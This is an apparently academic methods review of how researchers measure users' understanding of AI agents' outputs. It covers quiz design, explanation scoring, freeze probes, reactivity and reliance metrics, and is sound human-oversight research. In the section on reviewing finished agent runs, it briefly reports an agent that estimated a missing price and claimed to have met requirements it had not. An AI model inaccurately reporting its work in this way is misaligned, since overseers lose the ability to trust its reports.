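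Users need to compare sources because a single source can be consistent and still wrong. In one task, the prompt left out an instruction to put non-fiction books on a third sheet. The agent followed the prompt, so its steps matched its output, and participants could find the omission only by comparing both with the task's requirements. A good test therefore includes a question that takes more than one source to answer. For the expense report, that could be "Does the rate the agent used match the one your employer requires?"

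### Set questions, and ways to answer them without understanding

Set questions are quick to mark and can target the exact detail that matters. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used four multiple-choice questions for each piece of code, covering how to maintain it, what it does overall, what happens when it runs, and how it is structured. However, people can often get such questions right for reasons other than understanding.

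The simplest is guessing. If *p* is the share of questions a person gets right and *g* is the chance of guessing one correctly, an estimate of the share they really knew is

(*p* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

A score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers on questions with four options, but only 20% on yes-or-no questions. These estimates assume that people guess blindly when they don't know the answer, so they overstate the knowledge of someone who can rule out two silly options. Researchers can add "I don't know" as an answer, but then cautious people score lower than bold ones who know equally little.

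People can also work out answers from the task itself, without reading the output. Anyone who saw the request could say that the expense agent turned francs into dollars. A worker who knows the rule could also answer "the day of purchase" to "Which day's rate did it use?", and she would be right whenever the agent had followed the rule. Researchers can screen for this by giving the questions to some people who have seen the request but not the output, and dropping any question they answer well.

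In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game website with AI, then asked each student 12 questions about their own code. A language model wrote the wrong options, which might have given the answers away by differing in style from the real code. To check this, two other students answered 12 questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is too few answers for a precise estimate, but enough to show that the correct options weren't obvious.

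People can also find answers in the test itself. When Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tried out a programming quiz on 20 people, screen recordings showed participants scrolling to find answers in the code printed with other questions. The researchers then split the quiz across several pages so that no page contained hints to its own questions. A bigger problem in two earlier trials was that people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, 35% of them in the first trial and about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. After those trials, Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens.

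### Quizzes after assisted work

In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin studied what people learn while working with AI. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

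The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference, and was not significantly faster. The gap is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, gives the averages in its summary as 50% with AI and 67% without.

The gap was largest on the questions about bugs. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. This practice may explain their higher scores, though the researchers hadn't planned the comparison between question types.

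They also watched the recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
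| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People chose how to use the assistant, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The top score is also the average of just two people. We therefore can't conclude from the table that asking for explanations protects understanding, but the result is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to ask for explanations.

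The effect of AI access on test scores may depend on what people are trying to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a learning session did better on the test that followed, and part of the advantage remained a week later. Their ratings of their own knowledge did not rise, which is the reverse of the usual overconfidence. Students who had been given AI broke the rules during the test more often, but excluding rule-breakers still left an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. These students were there to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, which may explain the different results.

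A quiz on a library tests knowledge of the library, which is different from understanding an assistant's output. A programmer could follow every line the assistant wrote and still miss a question about a part of Trio that the code used in passing, while someone who knew Trio well could answer it without having read the code. To find out whether people understood the output, researchers need to ask about the output.

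### Memory and understanding

When researchers do ask about people's own work, they often hide it first, so the answers depend on memory. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had students write three short C programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. In the 55 cases they analysed, the ChatGPT group earned 89% of the marks for their code and the web search group earned 69%. The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their submissions. The ChatGPT group scored 41%, compared with 53% for the web search group. When asked to write out a line of their own code, 48% of the ChatGPT group could do so accurately, compared with 85% of the web search group.

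Someone who can't quote a line may still understand it when it is on the screen. Typing a line makes it easier to remember, and the students without ChatGPT also spent longer on the task, about 24 minutes compared with 16 for those who used it. A memory test is therefore probably too harsh for a user deciding what to do about the output in front of them. It is fairer for long tasks, where a user may have to remember at step four what they saw at step two.

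In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, one group of students used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students answered several kinds of question. Some tested recognition, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's code. Others asked what a snippet was for, or how changing it would affect the website.

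The students with the agent built more accurate websites but scored much lower on the questions overall. They did worse on the questions about recognition and about what a snippet was for. There was no gap on the questions about altering a snippet, which are the closest of the four types to a prediction test. So some of the overall difference reflects memory, although the results on purpose suggest that not all of it does.

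The students also had 20 minutes to add three features to their websites without the agent. This task comes closest to testing whether they could work with the code. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, perhaps because they began with more complete websites. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the first website, the students who had used the agent did worse. But the agent had affected that quality, so this comparison is open to post-treatment bias and doesn't show that less understanding made the code harder to extend.

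Leaving the output visible during a test reduces the role of memory, but people may then skip the reading and look up each answer. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* shows the code during the quiz but allows only two to three minutes for the four questions. The time limit discourages rereading, though it also penalises people who understand the code but work slowly.

Another way to test understanding is to change the output and see whether people notice. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, put small errors into code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked 35 people to find them. This test works on any program, whoever wrote it, and is easy to mark. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI, and finished 20% faster.

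Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that memory could still have helped participants, because people can compare their own code with what they remember typing. The test also tells people that there are errors to find. Like tests that plant errors in written reasoning, it measures how well people search for errors once they know they should, whereas the worker with a plausible total of $1,220 has no such warning.

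### Explaining in one's own words

Asking people to explain the output in their own words avoids most of these problems with set questions. A correct explanation is hard to guess, and people reveal mistakes that researchers would not have thought to include as answer options. However, explanations are difficult to mark.

Sabouri and colleagues scored each spoken explanation of the spreadsheet agent's work by counting the steps, reasons, formulas, specific values and errors the participant mentioned. Scores were significantly higher with the agent that paused after each step (p = 0.015). People said more about steps, reasons and formulas after using the pausing agent, and talked mainly about errors after using the other one.

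People earn points under this scoring for mentioning something, whether or not it is true. Suppose the worker says, "It multiplied 600 francs by 1.15 because that was the rate on the day I paid." She has named a step, a reason and a specific value, so she earns three points, even though she is wrong about which day's rate it used. A colleague who correctly says "It used the wrong day's rate" might earn two. The pausing agent also displayed its formulas and reasons beside each step, so participants could have scored well by repeating what they had just read.

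Researchers would do better to mark explanations against what actually happened. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), on programmers who work with AI agents, uses one score for a coherent account of how the work went and another for a correct explanation of the finished code. This matters because people can give a clear and confident history of a task ("I asked for a fix, it changed two files, the tests passed") without knowing what the change does. To discourage people from repeating the agent's explanation, the researcher can ask about a case it didn't cover, such as a hotel bill paid over two days.

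Two people may mark the same explanation differently, so researchers usually have at least two markers and report how well they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two markers judge 100 explanations, each calls 80 of them correct, and they agree on 85. Even if both had marked at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

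kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement of 85% is less impressive than it sounds because some of it would happen by chance. Sabouri and colleagues settled disagreements about the explanations by discussion and gave no agreement figure for them. Discussion produces a single score, but readers can't tell how much that score depended on who took part. The kappa of 0.91 in their paper comes from an earlier study with eight people.

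Bergh and colleagues marked answers more carefully. Three people scored every answer from 0 to 2 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and their agreement was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two markers. Hiding the group from markers is especially important for explanations, because a marker who expects AI users to understand less may read a vague answer less generously. High agreement doesn't show that the test measures understanding, because markers can easily agree on whether someone has quoted a line of code correctly, which a person can do without understanding it.

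### Choosing a test for the output

Most of these studies used code, which suits testing unusually well because researchers can run it to find the right answer. Other outputs need different tests:

| Output | Test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Predict what it returns for a chosen input | Pick an input for which the code and its description give different results |
| Plan | Say what the agent will do in a particular case, such as a missing receipt | The plan must settle the answer, so that common sense alone isn't enough |
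| Prose | Answer questions about what follows from the text, then explain the main point | Try the questions on people who haven't read it |
| Record of an agent's actions | List the steps, then say how one step used the result of another | Score invented steps as well as missing ones |

For code, a researcher can also ask "Is this what the function should return?" and so give credit to people like the ten students who found the fault but couldn't work out the result. People who can't program can take a version of the same test in which they predict what a spreadsheet or website will do when they change something.

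A plan hasn't produced anything yet, so a useful test checks whether the user can foresee a result they wouldn't want. Listing the plan's steps shows only that the user has read it. If the expense agent's plan says "convert all amounts at the current rate", the researcher could ask what the agent will claim for a meal bought last week. A worker who gives the right figure has understood the plan, whether or not she knows that her employer would reject the claim.

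Understanding of prose is the hardest to test, because readers can answer many questions by finding a matching phrase. If a summary says that sales fell after a price rise, a reader can answer "What happened to sales?" by finding the word "fell". To answer "Does the summary say that the price rise caused the fall?", the reader has to notice that the summary doesn't give a cause. Markers also need to agree beforehand on which inferences the text supports.

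The most informative questions about a record of an agent's actions are about how the steps connect. In the hardest task that Wu and colleagues set, the agent read the existing customer reviews but never used them. Someone could list every step correctly without noticing this. Asking "What did the agent do with the reviews it read?" would reveal who had noticed, but it would also prompt everyone else to go back and check.

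## When to ask: during the step, after it, or at the end

If a question about the customer reviews sends everyone back to check them, the researcher can no longer see who would have checked unprompted. Researchers call it reactivity when measuring people's behaviour changes that behaviour. Waiting until the task is over avoids the problem, but then the answers depend on memory. The office worker may have noticed the $1.15 rate at step two and forgotten it by step four. If she can't name the rate at the end, the researcher may wrongly conclude that she never saw it.

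Later events can also change how people remember a step. Once the accounts department has rejected her report, the worker may sincerely recall that the conversion looked odd, even if it didn't at the time. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in people's ratings of their own awareness, which may be too high after they do well at a task and too low after they do badly.

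Even within a single step, asking the worker a question before she acts may change what she does, while asking afterwards may measure what she learned by acting. For example, she could open step two without knowing which rate the agent used, check it for that reason, and then answer correctly. Her answer would wrongly suggest that she understood the step when she decided to check it.

### Freezing the task

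Aviation researchers faced this problem long before AI assistants, when they wanted to know what pilots understood mid-flight. They call this understanding situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving information, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At step two of the expense report, the worker might perceive that the rate is $1.15, comprehend that it belongs to the wrong day, and project that the total will be too high.

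Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes a simulation at random moments and hides the display while participants answer questions about all three levels of situation awareness. The simulation then continues, and researchers compare the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. Hiding the display prevents participants from looking up the answers, and random timing makes it harder to prepare for the questions. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT also detects differences better with random freezes than with questions saved for the end.

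Another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running and the display visible. It presents one question at a time and records whether people answer correctly and how quickly. People can postpone a question until they are less busy.

Moens and colleagues compared these methods using 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies. One measure was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected, for example between two display designs. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%, and SAGAT's was 85.5% across 152 studies. SAGAT's rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants, and separate analysis of each level or question.

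These figures probably make SAGAT look better than it is. A method scores well on sensitivity when it produces the result researchers predicted, and studies that found no effect may not have been published. Much of the evidence also comes from Endsley's own syntheses. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised one of them in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* for selecting results by statistical significance, which exaggerates the link between awareness and performance. In health care, *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* rated the quality of evidence for several versions of SAGAT from moderate to very low.

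Reviewers disagree about whether freezes disrupt the task. Some of the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined call SAGAT intrusive, but another found no harm to performance or workload in any of 11 SAGAT studies. The same review found harm in 6 of 15 SPAM studies. Questions may also improve performance, for example when a question about a dial leads a pilot to look at it and fly better. A researcher who looks only for worse performance will miss that effect.

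Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that SAGAT is limited outside the laboratory because it requires freezing a simulation. Pausing is much easier with AI agents. The expense agent can wait after step two while the worker answers a question, and nothing will have changed when she returns. The researcher still has to choose between hiding the output, which tests memory, and leaving it visible, which lets the worker look up the rate. If it stays visible, the researcher may learn more from how long she takes to answer than from whether she is right.

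### Rating each exchange after the conversation

A conversation with a chatbot already consists of separate exchanges, so researchers can let people finish it and then ask about each one. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for mathematical help from language models in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. On their platform, CheckMate, participants ranging from undergraduates to professors worked on proving undergraduate-level theorems with an AI assistant. They didn't know whether they were using InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. After each conversation, they rated every response for mathematical correctness and helpfulness on separate scales from 0 to 6. The published data contain 261 rated exchanges.

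The correctness and helpfulness ratings usually rose and fell together, but not always. Some responses got 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, sometimes because they were too long. One response from GPT-4 got 2 for correctness, which meant "Multiple critical maths errors", but 4 for helpfulness. It contained the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem that the participant could use. People may therefore have good reason to use part of an output even when they know the output contains errors. A researcher who records only that they used it could mistake this for over-reliance.

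The ratings also help explain why people stopped. Participants tended to end a conversation when they had rated a response above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. These endings would look the same in a log, although some people had got what they needed and others had given up.

Participants judged correctness themselves, so the ratings measure whether they believed a response was correct. Because they gave these ratings after the conversation, the ratings are also less useful for explaining what they did next. Suppose a student accepts a faulty lemma in the second exchange, builds on it, and discovers the error in the fifth. If she gives the second response a low rating after the conversation, a researcher would think she had knowingly built on a bad answer.

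Ratings generally fell as conversations went on. Collins and colleagues describe cycles in which people kept correcting a model that kept making mistakes, and these probably explain part of the fall. But people who got a good answer early also left early, so the later exchanges came disproportionately from conversations that were going badly.

### Labelling a recording

A recording can help people remember what they were thinking at each moment. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used recordings this way in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as programmers typed. Copilot's log recorded whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, but not whether they had read it first.

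Twenty-one programmers worked on a coding task for up to about 20 minutes. Within minutes of finishing, each watched a recording of their screen, which the researchers had split into segments wherever a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one. The programmer gave each segment one of 12 labels, such as verifying a suggestion, writing new code or "Deferring Thought For Later", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so later.

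The programmers labelled 3,137 segments and answered "don't know" for another 353. Two of them gave 244 of those answers because their recordings were unclear, so few of the answers seem to be due to forgetting.

The labels distinguished acceptances that looked identical in the log. Programmers later edited 18% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting, compared with 53% of those they had put off verifying. In the log, they accepted the second kind an average of 3.25 seconds after it appeared, but they spent an average of 15.21 seconds on it when their later checking was included.

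Hindsight may have widened the gap between 18% and 53%. When programmers labelled a segment, they already knew whether they had gone back to edit the code, and those who had might have concluded that they had always meant to. Only 61 segments had the deferring label, so a few mistakes would matter. The labels also describe what programmers were doing rather than what they understood, so a segment labelled "verifying" could have ended in a correct or an incorrect judgement.

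Labelling takes a lot of time. The programmers spent an average of about 12 minutes on the task, in a session that lasted about an hour. Today's agents can work for much longer, so a researcher would have to choose a few moments to replay. It would help to stop the recording just before the user acts and ask, "Did you think this was right at that point?" The user would still know how the task ended, but the recording wouldn't show it again.

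### When clicks and answers disagree

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) compared what people did during a task with what they reported immediately afterwards. The 114 participants monitored four simulated drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers. Each of the 20 scenes lasted 17.25 seconds, during which three or four numbers reached a critical level and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand warned them about some of these problems, and an AI assistant gave spoken alerts. After each scene, participants marked every number on the grid as critical, possibly critical or not critical.

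One group's assistant described each problem in full, for example "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. The other group's assistant left out details that the briefing had covered. It might say only "battery low", which left more time for problems that people didn't expect.

| | Shorter alerts | Full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems clicked, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems clicked, after a briefing on most of them | 85.7% | 82.4% |
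| Problems clicked, after a briefing on few of them | 86.0% | 74.5% |

People with the shorter alerts clicked on more problems overall, a statistically significant difference, but their reports after the scenes were not reliably more accurate. Das and colleagues say the clicks and reports often didn't match, although both were supposed to reflect what a person believed about the drones.

A click records what someone believes at the moment they act. But some clicks need little understanding, because anyone who hears "drone 3, battery low" can find the right number by following the words. Clicks after an incomplete alert are better evidence of understanding. After these alerts, people chose a correct number first 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29.0% expected from the words alone, so they must have been using other information, such as the briefing.

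A report collected after the scene also tests memory. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". People may have understood each problem, dealt with it and let it go, or they may have reacted to each alert without ever forming a picture of the whole scene. Das and colleagues can't tell which happened, and suggest asking about the same problem twice, straight after the click and again at the end.

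Asking people twice helps them remember the answer the second time. It would be safer to assign people at random to be asked either straight after clicking or at the end. If 80% of the first group can identify a problem and 50% of the second group can, the 30-point difference is a fair estimate of how much people forget. If only 50% of the first group can identify it, forgetting isn't the main explanation for the second group's result.

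Whether forgetting matters depends on the task. A drone operator who has fixed the battery may never need to think about it again, but the office worker needs to remember the exchange rate if a colleague asks about it a week later.

### Questions that change what people do

Some AI products interrupt users with questions to make them think. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and they can look very much like probes. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds in an experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed five AI plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts the AI had written from them. Three plans contained a planted error. For example, one plan for analysing mixed app reviews included a step to emphasise the positive ones.

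Everyone began by rating how well they understood the plan, from "I do not understand the plan at all" to "I understand the plan fully". They also rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready. What came next depended on their group:

- 45 people identified the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan.
- 50 people chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
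- 59 people answered both sets of questions.
- 60 people answered no extra questions and simply clicked a button to proceed.

Finally, everyone rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted faulty work.

Over-reliance was lowest among people who answered the questions about assumptions and highest among those who answered the "what if" questions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no extra questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance, but their main comparisons support this only relative to asking "what if".

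An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that feedback was accurate 33% of the time with the assumption questions, 52% with no extra questions and 58% with the "what if" questions. This reverses the order in the main results, although the researchers describe the two analyses as consistent. In the adjusted analysis, faulty plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones, but the raw results show the opposite. The researchers may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in one of the analyses, but readers can't be sure which analysis is right.

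Participants' opinions of the questions were a poor guide to whether the questions reduced over-reliance. People who answered both sets rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered only one set, but they didn't over-rely significantly less than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues also say that people found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but that difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the "what if" questions.

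Two reasonable questions about the same plan led to different amounts of over-reliance. This is worrying for measurement because a study could use either one as a probe. "What happens if this step fails or changes?" is close to a prediction test, and a question about assumptions would show whether someone knew why the AI chose a step. If two research teams used different probes, they might find different rates of over-reliance and wrongly attribute the difference to the AI systems they were studying.

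All four groups answered the opening question about understanding, so the experiment can't show whether that question had an effect of its own. It may have made everyone read the plan more carefully, including the people who got no extra questions. A quick self-rating may affect people less than a test question does, since Ariel and colleagues found that students usually gained nothing from rating their learning. But those students were learning from texts, and asking a worker for a rating could still remind her that she hasn't looked at step two.

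The drone experiment has a similar gap. Before each scene, participants marked which numbers they expected to become critical, which made them rehearse the briefing. The assistant with shorter alerts depended on people remembering the briefing, so the rehearsal may have helped its users more than the other group.

### Measuring and limiting reactivity

The most direct way to detect reactivity is to leave some people alone. Suppose 500 workers use the expense agent. A random 100 never hear about any questions. The other 400 know that one question will appear at some point, and the researcher picks the step at random for each of them. The question comes before they choose their next action. These invented figures show how many correct the exchange rate at step two:

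| Group | People | Correct the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never told about questions | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Question comes later, at step three or four | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| Question came earlier, at step one | 100 | 38 (38%) |
| Question comes at step two | 100 | 50 (50%) |

If the researcher had questioned everyone at step two, the study would have reported that half of workers correct the rate, when only 30% do so if nobody questions them. The other two groups help explain the difference. People still waiting for their question correct the rate slightly more often than people who don't expect one, perhaps because they read more carefully. An earlier question may have a small lasting effect, but most of the increase comes from the question at step two itself.

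The small differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference between 30% and 35% runs from about −6 to 16 points. Estimating that difference to within five points either way would take nearly 700 people in each group. So when a study with 100 people per group reports "no significant reactivity", its questions may still have changed the behaviour of one person in ten.

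Choosing the step at random also keeps workers from treating a question as a warning, which they would soon do if questions appeared only at faulty steps. But each worker answers only once, so the researcher can't tell whether any individual knows which steps they understand least. The groups also become harder to compare at later steps, because workers' earlier corrections will have changed what they see.

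The wording of a question should reveal as little as possible. "Which exchange rate did the agent use?" draws attention to the rate, but "Is the rate from the right day?" nearly gives the error away. A researcher could ask some workers about the rate and others about the number of receipts. If only the question about the rate increases corrections, it is probably acting as a hint. If both questions do, the interruption itself is probably making people more careful.

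Short questions also leave people with more attention for the task. Participants in the drone study had to review 24 numbers before and after each of 20 scenes. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, but the scenes totaled less than six minutes of monitoring. One participant reported having "struggled to even answer" the questions after each round. For the expense agent, one question with a few answer options would take seconds, and the researcher could show it while the worker waits for the agent.

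Letting people postpone a question makes it less disruptive, but Moens and colleagues warn that this can bias the results, because people will answer when their workload is lower. If a study includes an "Ask me later" button, the researcher should record when each person uses it and how long they wait. A worker who postpones the question at step two and answers it at step four may have gone back to check the rate in between.

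## Experiments: whether better understanding changes the next action

Researchers can also change what users see without interrupting them, then count what they do next. This shows whether the change affected users' actions, but not whether better understanding was the reason, and most experiments with AI systems never test that.

### Scoring actions against actual correctness

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for experiments in which people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. A low RAIR means people ignore good advice, and a low RSR means they over-rely on bad advice.

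Suppose 100 workers convert a hotel bill themselves, then see the agent's figure and decide what to claim:

| Worker's first figure | Agent's figure | Workers | Claim the right amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and RSR is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Researchers need both, because a worker who always copies the agent has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Berger and colleagues found that people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. In decisions with two options, those rates would give a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%.

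The ratios leave out the ten workers whose first answer was wrong and who then saw a wrong figure from the agent. If the agent had made the same mistake, its figure would have seemed to confirm theirs, and they would have claimed the wrong amount more confidently. The ratios also require people to answer before they see the agent's answer, which they don't usually do when they hand a whole task to an agent.

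### Reviewing an agent's finished work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a record of its actions with screenshots.

The researchers began by watching people use the existing record. In the hardest task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

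The next study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a "specification", which listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked answer and 15 of 23 with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable in a flowchart even when one of its steps contains a mistake that the flowchart doesn't show, whereas the diagram that Wu and colleagues tested helped most when the error was visible in it. However, the study used different tasks for each summary, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to spot.

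For the final study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original record. Half of the answers were wrong. The error counts below follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings:

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
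| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than before. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, but this increase is barely statistically significant and is based on 22 judgements, some of them by the same people.

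The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the specification by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The display made the agent's claims easier to read but no more reliable. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit.

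Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the answer was correct, how confident they were and why. They didn't test whether participants knew what the agent had done, so they only assumed that the new display improved understanding. The final study also didn't require participants to correct anything, so it measured their beliefs rather than their next action.

### Working through the AI's steps

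People should understand a step better if they check it themselves than if they read a summary. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who checked factual claims with an AI system. The system split each claim into three smaller facts and looked for evidence on Wikipedia. For example, to check one claim about a trade agreement, a person had to establish that the agreement was a treaty, that it extended trade rules to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization belonged to it.

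Participants judged ten claims, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of them. One group saw only the AI's final verdict, and another also saw its verdict on each smaller fact. A third group had to judge the smaller facts themselves before seeing the AI's verdicts. A fourth group did the same and also rated how useful each document was, which the researchers hoped would make them read more carefully.

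| Average result | Final verdict only | AI's steps shown | Judged the steps | Judged the steps and rated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct, AI right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Final answer correct, AI wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| RAIR | 60% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| RSR | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

Seeing the AI's steps made people more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Judging the steps first seems to have protected against this, but it also made people reject more good advice. People who saw only the final verdict did best overall, with 71% of their answers correct, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

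He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can beat the simple version when the AI is misleading. On the three claims that the AI got wrong, working through the steps did better on two and much worse on the third, and the two versions had the same average across all three.

The RSR figures are rough because the AI gave each person only three wrong verdicts. People who had judged the steps also gave different first answers from people who hadn't, so the ratios compare different sets of cases, a form of post-treatment bias. The researchers also excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes. This probably removed more hasty people from the quickest version, which would make that version look better.

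The experiment included something close to a test of understanding, because two groups judged the smaller facts. People in these groups got 73% of them right on average. The more accurate half then got 70% of the full claims right, compared with 58% for the less accurate half. The more accurate half was also more likely to switch to good advice (59% against 41%), but about as likely to resist bad advice (56% against 55%).

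This is weak evidence that understanding the steps improved their final answers. People who are good at checking small facts can probably check large ones well too, whatever the AI shows them. Even the more accurate half did no better than the average person who saw only the final verdict. When the researchers asked people to rate the documents so that they would consider the steps more carefully, accuracy on the steps fell, possibly because the ratings made the task significantly more mentally demanding.

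### Changing the plan and supervising the work

Users can both judge and change what an agent does at a step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent's plans for three of the six tasks had faults.

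The researchers separately varied whether participants could edit the plan or had to accept it, and whether they could control the agent's actions during the work, which produced four groups. Participants with control over the actions could approve each one, give the agent feedback or choose the action themselves. The others saw the agent carry out the plan automatically.

Taking part helped people fix faulty plans and execution mistakes, so the agent completed tasks more successfully. It didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent, because they often trusted plans that were plausible but wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

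The people who took part in the agent's work may have acted better because they followed it more closely, or because they had buttons for changing it. Someone in the automatic version could have understood a mistake and still had no way to fix it. A group that reviewed every action but couldn't change any would have helped to separate the two explanations.

He and colleagues measured trust and performance but did not test understanding. They counted trust in a plan as justified only if experts had rated the plan 5 out of 5. A plan that covered the whole task but left out one detail scored 4, so they counted anyone who trusted it as misjudging it, even though that person could have reasonably expected to supply the detail later. The people who edited their plans also judged different plans from those who couldn't, which makes the trust figures harder to compare.

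### Better judgement, or more acceptance?

Experiments like these may show that people act better when they understand an output better, or that explanations mostly make people more confident, so they accept more outputs, whether correct or not. Measures from signal detection theory can help tell these possibilities apart. Better judgement should raise *d*′, while more acceptance should lower *c* and leave *d*′ about the same.

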